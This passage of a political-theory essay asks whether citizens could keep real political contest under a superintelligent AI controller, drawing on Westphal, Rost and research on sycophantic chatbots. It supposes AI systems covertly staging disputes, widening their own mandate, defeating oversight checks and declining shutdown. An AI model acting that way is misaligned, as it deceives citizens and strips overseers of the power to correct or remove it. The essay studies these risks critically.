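- People can challenge the rules as well as the results. Westphal wants constitutions that citizens can reinterpret and change, and courts that may reject a law but must leave parliament to write the replacement.
- The rivals have comparable power, so that each has a real chance of winning.

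### What is wrong with needing permission?

Porto Alegre never wrote its budgeting process into municipal law, so the city can restructure or abandon it. Lowndes and Paxton count this as a strength because it stops anyone from treating the rules as finished. But it also makes the process depend on the city's permission. The process is still a real contest, because residents can vote out a mayor who abolishes it. Most contests need somebody's permission, and whether they are real depends on the participants having some power over whoever gives it.

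The philosopher Philip Pettit defines freedom as non-domination, which means that nobody has unchecked power to interfere in your life, whether or not they use it. On this view, a slave whose kind master never gives an order is still unfree. Rost (2026), in *Evaluating Bounded Superintelligent Authority in Multi-Level Governance*, applies this idea to AI and concludes that even a perfectly benevolent superintelligent governor would dominate people who had no effective way to contest its decisions.

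Parents might let their children vote on where to spend the summer holiday, and honour the result every year. The children argue hard and learn something about persuasion, but they don't govern the family. Citizens under a permissive AI controller would be in a similar position. Agonists who value contest as part of freedom or political equality would therefore say that, however lively the debates were, citizens lacked the most important part, which is governing.

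Someone who values contest for its effects has less reason to object to an AI controller keeping it open. If the debates bring neglected complaints to light and the law changes in response, the benefits are real, but they last only as long as the controller allows the contest. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 2% chance each year that the controller closes it. The chance that it is still open after fifty years is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. Democracies also collapse, but people have restored many of them, whereas nobody could restore the contest against the controller's will.

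### A controller that only keeps the peace

If the controller only prevented violence, people would keep their parliaments, courts and elections, and the five conditions could hold among them about as well as they do in a democracy now. The opposition might be safer, since nobody could beat up its supporters. Westphal treats giving up violence as the moral minimum for agonistic politics, so this controller seems to enforce only what agonists already ask for.

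But people disagree about what violence is. Möllhoff points out that Westphal leaves open whether the minimum covers only physical violence. In the abortion dispute, people disagree even about what counts as physical violence, because one side believes abortion kills a child. A controller that had promised to stop all killing would have to decide whether that side is right, and either answer would settle the main question in the dispute.

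It would also have to take a position on governments. If an elected president cancelled the next election and people rose up, stopping the uprising would keep the president in power, while removing the president would mean deciding who may govern. A peacekeeper could avoid such choices only by allowing some violence.

Its role would probably grow as well. Rost describes three ways a superintelligent authority could expand beyond a limited mandate. Legislatures might give it more tasks because it had done the first ones well. It might exceed its mandate in a crisis, and people might approve afterwards because it had succeeded. The boundaries between tasks are also vague, so it could often find a reason to extend its work. A parliament that had watched it prevent every riot for ten years might ask it to run the police, and later the courts. Each step could be democratic and still leave citizens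 with less to decide.

Even so, citizens could fight about taxes, schools and most other things with a real prospect of winning. That is more political contest than most people in history have had. They might also debate whether the controller itself should exist, and even vote against it, but this would have no effect unless the controller agreed to go.

### A controller that stages disputes

A different controller might agree with Mill that opinions decay when nobody opposes them, and decide that its citizens need something to argue about. It could keep the dispute over assisted dying going for decades by quietly giving more money, better speakers and a larger audience to whichever side was losing.

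This arrangement would satisfy Nietzsche's condition better than any real democracy does. The controller would keep the rivals evenly matched, as the Greeks did by ostracism, but without banishing anybody. Control of the law might pass between them every few years, so the losers would always have hope. But nobody could win by persuading people. If the disabled man found an argument that convinced the whole country, the controller would have to change some people's minds back.

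If the nurse did not know about the staging, she would spend years working for a lasting victory that the controller had made impossible. If she did know, she would have little reason to go on. The boy who slipped his father Monopoly money also kept a contest going for its own sake, but his father at least knew they were playing a game.

Some of the benefits might survive. The citizens would be sincere, so the finding that devil's advocates stimulate less thought than real dissenters does not count against the scheme. People might also become better at arguing and clearer about their own values, which Owen would welcome. But open contest corrects bad laws only if the side with the better argument can win and stay ahead, and here the controller would help the other side recover. People harmed by a law would be heard and would occasionally get relief, but the law would then return.

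The staging also depends on the controller keeping its own role closed to dispute. A movement that discovered the staging and demanded an end to it would threaten every other dispute the controller had arranged. The controller would have to suppress the movement or, worse, give it an opposition and manage that contest too.

### A controller that obeys the result

A third controller hosts the debates and carries out whatever the citizens decide. It never picks only the decisions it prefers, so Westphal's complaint applies to it less than to most present governments. If the citizens permit assisted dying this year and forbid it in five years, the controller enforces each law in turn.

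A host still has a good deal of influence, because it chooses the question, the participants and the information they receive. Organisers of citizens' assemblies usually select members at random, but Westphal would rather choose them so that every side of the conflict is represented. A random group of fifty people discussing assisted dying could easily include nobody with a severe disability. Choosing by sides would correct this, but someone has to decide what the sides are, and if the controller decided, the people it overlooked would have nowhere to complain. The citizens could take over these choices, and a truly obedient controller would let them.

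The hardest test is a vote to limit the controller or switch it off. AI researchers call a system corrigible if it accepts correction and shutdown even though it has reasons to resist. Rost sees several ways in which a superintelligent system might do this:

1. It sincerely values accepting limits.
2. Its design makes resistance impossible, however clever it is.
3. It lacks the ability to resist.
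4. It reasons its way to accepting limits, because it governs better when people trust it.

Under the first and fourth, citizens still depend on the system's goodwill, though that goodwill may be very reliable. Under the second and third, they have real power over the system, but then it could not end the argument whenever it chose, so it would not be an AI controller. Citizens can therefore be sure they can contest a system's authority only if it is not a controller. This follows almost directly from the definition. In practice, anyone who wants to keep the contest open should try to prevent such power from arising, and should not rely on giving its holder good intentions.

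A few people in history have given up great power voluntarily. In 458 BC the Romans made Cincinnatus dictator to handle a military emergency, and he resigned after sixteen days. Rost argues that the office worked because the dictator was not much more capable than other Romans, lived among people who expected him to step down, and would have faced consequences if he had refused. An AI controller might behave as well as Cincinnatus did, but none of these pressures would force it to do so.

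### Checks that fail together

Rost deliberately examined an easier case than an AI controller. He imagined a superintelligent system that tries to do its job, has authority over only a few matters, such as monitoring treaties, and needs renewed approval at regular intervals. Human institutions may suspend or dissolve it. He tested this arrangement against six requirements drawn mostly from political theory. He found that it failed four of them, including non-domination, for reasons that better engineering alone would not remove.

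He compares the system to a central bank. A bank may explain its decisions badly, but legislators can still question its governor and appoint someone else next time. Each check can make up for a weakness in another, but all of them rely on people outside the bank who can judge whether it is doing well. If a system were so far ahead of its overseers that they could not judge its work, the checks would all fail together, because the overseers could not understand its explanations, tell whether its testimony was honest, or know when to replace it. The constitution would still include a right to override the system, but nobody could use it well.

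The same could happen to the conditions for a real contest. In a democracy, a campaign that loses in parliament may win in court, or expose a minister through the newspapers. Under the controller that hosts debates, voters, judges and journalists might all depend on it to understand what a law had done. If it misled them, even unintentionally, it would simultaneously block every route to reversing the law.

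Rost considers the objection that he has assumed his conclusion, since he judges a system that people cannot understand by standards that require understanding. He replies that the same standards give mixed results for existing institutions, so the standards are not rigged. This answers only part of the objection, because Rost calls a gap in ability "radical" when it is large enough to undermine the checks that work on existing institutions, which makes it true by definition that a radical gap undermines them. He needs evidence that a superintelligent system would be that far ahead and that people could not close the gap with better tools. He leaves room for doubt about the second claim. If the system's reasoning were merely hidden, researchers might learn to read it, and the problem would be much less serious than if no human mind could follow it.

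An AI controller might also be easy to understand. If a general used an AI system to seize power, everyone might see what he wanted and why, and still be unable to stop him. Rost's argument concerns a gap in ability, but the basic problem with a controller is a gap in power. Either gap would be enough to make the contest depend on the controller's permission.

Rost mentions one remedy, which is to have several superintelligent systems with different aims check one another. Like Nietzsche's "second genius", such rivals might well prevent any one system from becoming a controller. But citizens could be left with no part in the contest between machines. To take part, different groups of citizens would need real control over different systems.

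### Proposals for today's systems

Some researchers have tried to build contest into existing AI systems, namely search engines, chatbots, image generators and planning tools. Their work does not address an AI controller. The companies and public bodies that run the existing systems have to obey the law, and people can often switch to another product or vote for a different council.

The idea goes back at least to *Can an Algorithm be Agonistic?* (Crawford, 2016), which uses Mouffe's theory to examine how algorithms determine winners through hidden processes. After the Boston Marathon bombing in 2013, users of the website Reddit tried to identify the bombers. Hundreds voted for the theory that one suspect was a missing student, who in fact had nothing to do with the attack, and the theory rose to the top of the discussion. Many users disputed it at the time, but the ranking made it look like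 a consensus.

Crawford suggests that sites such as YouTube and Facebook could copy Wikipedia, where anyone can read an article's history and the arguments behind each change. If a site removed a video, the debate about whether to remove it would stay visible. This would let people see that a decision was disputed, but it would not by itself let them change the decision. Crawford did not test the proposal.

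Later designers have tested something similar. *Agonistic Image Generation* (2025) describes an image generator whose interface shows competing interpretations of the subject instead of simply trying to carry out the user's intention. In a test, it made users more critically reflective. This is encouraging, but a person can reflect on an image without having any say in how the system works.

In an article summarised in MINT's *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (2025), Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov examine three ways to give an AI system values: collecting opinions from a crowd, training it on people's ratings of its answers, and training it on a written set of principles. They argue that when reasonable people disagree, none of these methods gives the system's answers enough justification or political legitimacy. *Justice After Identity* (2026) warns of "alignment-induced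 consensus", in which a model writes a polished reconciliation of views that remain opposed, or offers generalities that avoid deciding whose interests must give way. For example, an answer on assisted dying might praise both dignity and the protection of life without mentioning that a law may have to sacrifice some of one for the other.

Two proposals for keeping such disagreement visible remain theoretical. *Value Alignment* (2024), a conference abstract, uses Mouffe's criticism of consensus to propose a model of agonistic value alignment, and discusses it alongside the Confucian idea of harmony. *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment* (2025) offers developers a framework for deciding where disagreement would improve their knowledge, so that they do not average it away.

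*From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* is more specific about what a chatbot should do. The chatbot should admit that its view is one among several, point out when a user's opinion conflicts with other reasonable ones, and change its position only when given a reason, not when the user just repeats the same opinion more angrily. The article proposes a score that separates principled changes of mind from giving in, and illustrates it with 198 trials of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 100 of GPT-4o, both since overtaken by newer models. Both tended to move towards the user's opinion on contested questions and seldom gave good reasons for doing so. The test was small, and it measured the problem without showing how to fix it. Someone also has to decide which reasons count as principled, and the article acknowledges that people will disagree about this too.

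These proposals would mostly make disagreement easier to see. Giving people power over a system goes further. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (2025) describes a project called contestable AI, which encourages debate between the people who design or use a public system and the people it affects. Its designers use the image of an "Agonistic Arena" as a guide. The image suggests an aim but does not establish who wins when the two sides disagree.

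Mushkani (2026), in *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses*, argues that people should be able to challenge the categories a system uses as well as its answers. In one project he examines, community members proposed 634 ideas about what makes a public space good, and workshops reduced these to six criteria, including safety and inclusivity. Participants then compared pairs of images, and the researchers used the majority's choices to train an image generator. People preferred its images to those of the original model more often than not. But many comparisons came out neutral, and these may have concealed disagreement or hard trade-offs that a simple preference could not express. A resident might also think a street is safe for shoppers but unsafe for teenagers whom the police keep stopping, and a single safety score cannot record both judgments.

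Mushkani wants affected people to have the standing to revise, veto or appeal against such categories, including after the system is in use. He offers questions for auditing whether they have this standing, based partly on eleven interviews with experts, but does not claim to have validated them. His proposal comes closest to meeting the agonists' conditions because it would open the rules to challenge. However, it depends on a council, court or regulator that can make the system's owner comply, and people would lack such a body under an AI controller.

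### A floor that nobody may negotiate

These proposals would open more to contest, but Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, argue that some of an AI system's values should be closed to it. They want developers to aim for competence, within limits set by factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Systems could adapt to different cultures and political outlooks as long as they stayed above this "non-negotiable floor". Where people regard bribes as normal, for example, a system that followed local preferences would help arrange one, but Kazeev and Phan think the system should refuse.

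They also reject letting the people concerned negotiate the standards. If the negotiators hold values that violate the floor, they may approve those values even through a fair procedure. Cohen made nearly the same objection to Hampshire with the example of the Sunday worship law.

Agonists also set floors. Mouffe excludes those who reject the democratic rules, and Westphal hopes that opponents can find common ground in rejecting universal evils, although Möllhoff asks how people would recognise them. Mouffe's floor restricts who may take part in politics, while Kazeev and Phan's restricts what a machine may do. A chatbot that refuses to invent evidence for the nurse's campaign still leaves her free to argue her case honestly, so in this respect Kazeev and Phan's floor restricts contest less than Mouffe's.

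Agonists have a reason to welcome the demand for honesty. Kazeev and Phan point out that a system that cared only about good outcomes would learn to tell people beneficial lies, and they forbid such lies however great the benefit. A controller that followed their rule could not secretly stage disputes to improve its citizens.

Lawfulness is more troublesome. Kazeev and Phan observe that most people who break the law do so for selfish reasons, and they treat unjust laws as a separate problem. But agonists are especially interested in the people who break the law for other reasons. American civil rights campaigners broke segregation laws to be heard, and a system that refused to help anyone plan an illegal sit-in would have made their work harder.

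Agonists would also object to the word "non-negotiable", since Mouffe wants even the limits of politics to stay open to dispute. For today's systems, the disagreement is smaller than that word suggests. Users may be unable to persuade a chatbot to drop its floor, but its developers can revise the floor, legislators can overrule the developers, and critics can publish objections to both.

If an AI controller had the same floor, nobody else could revise that floor. Lawfulness would hardly restrain a controller that made the laws. Agonists might therefore want to add another fixed rule that the controller must never close the contest, even if a majority votes to close it. They could defend the exception by arguing that such a vote would take the same choice away from everyone who came later. But the controller would still have to interpret the rule. If citizens voted to ban a party that wanted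 to abolish elections, the controller would have to decide whether the ban protected the contest or closed part of it. Democratic courts make such decisions too, but citizens can elect governments that appoint different judges, or amend the constitution the judges interpret.
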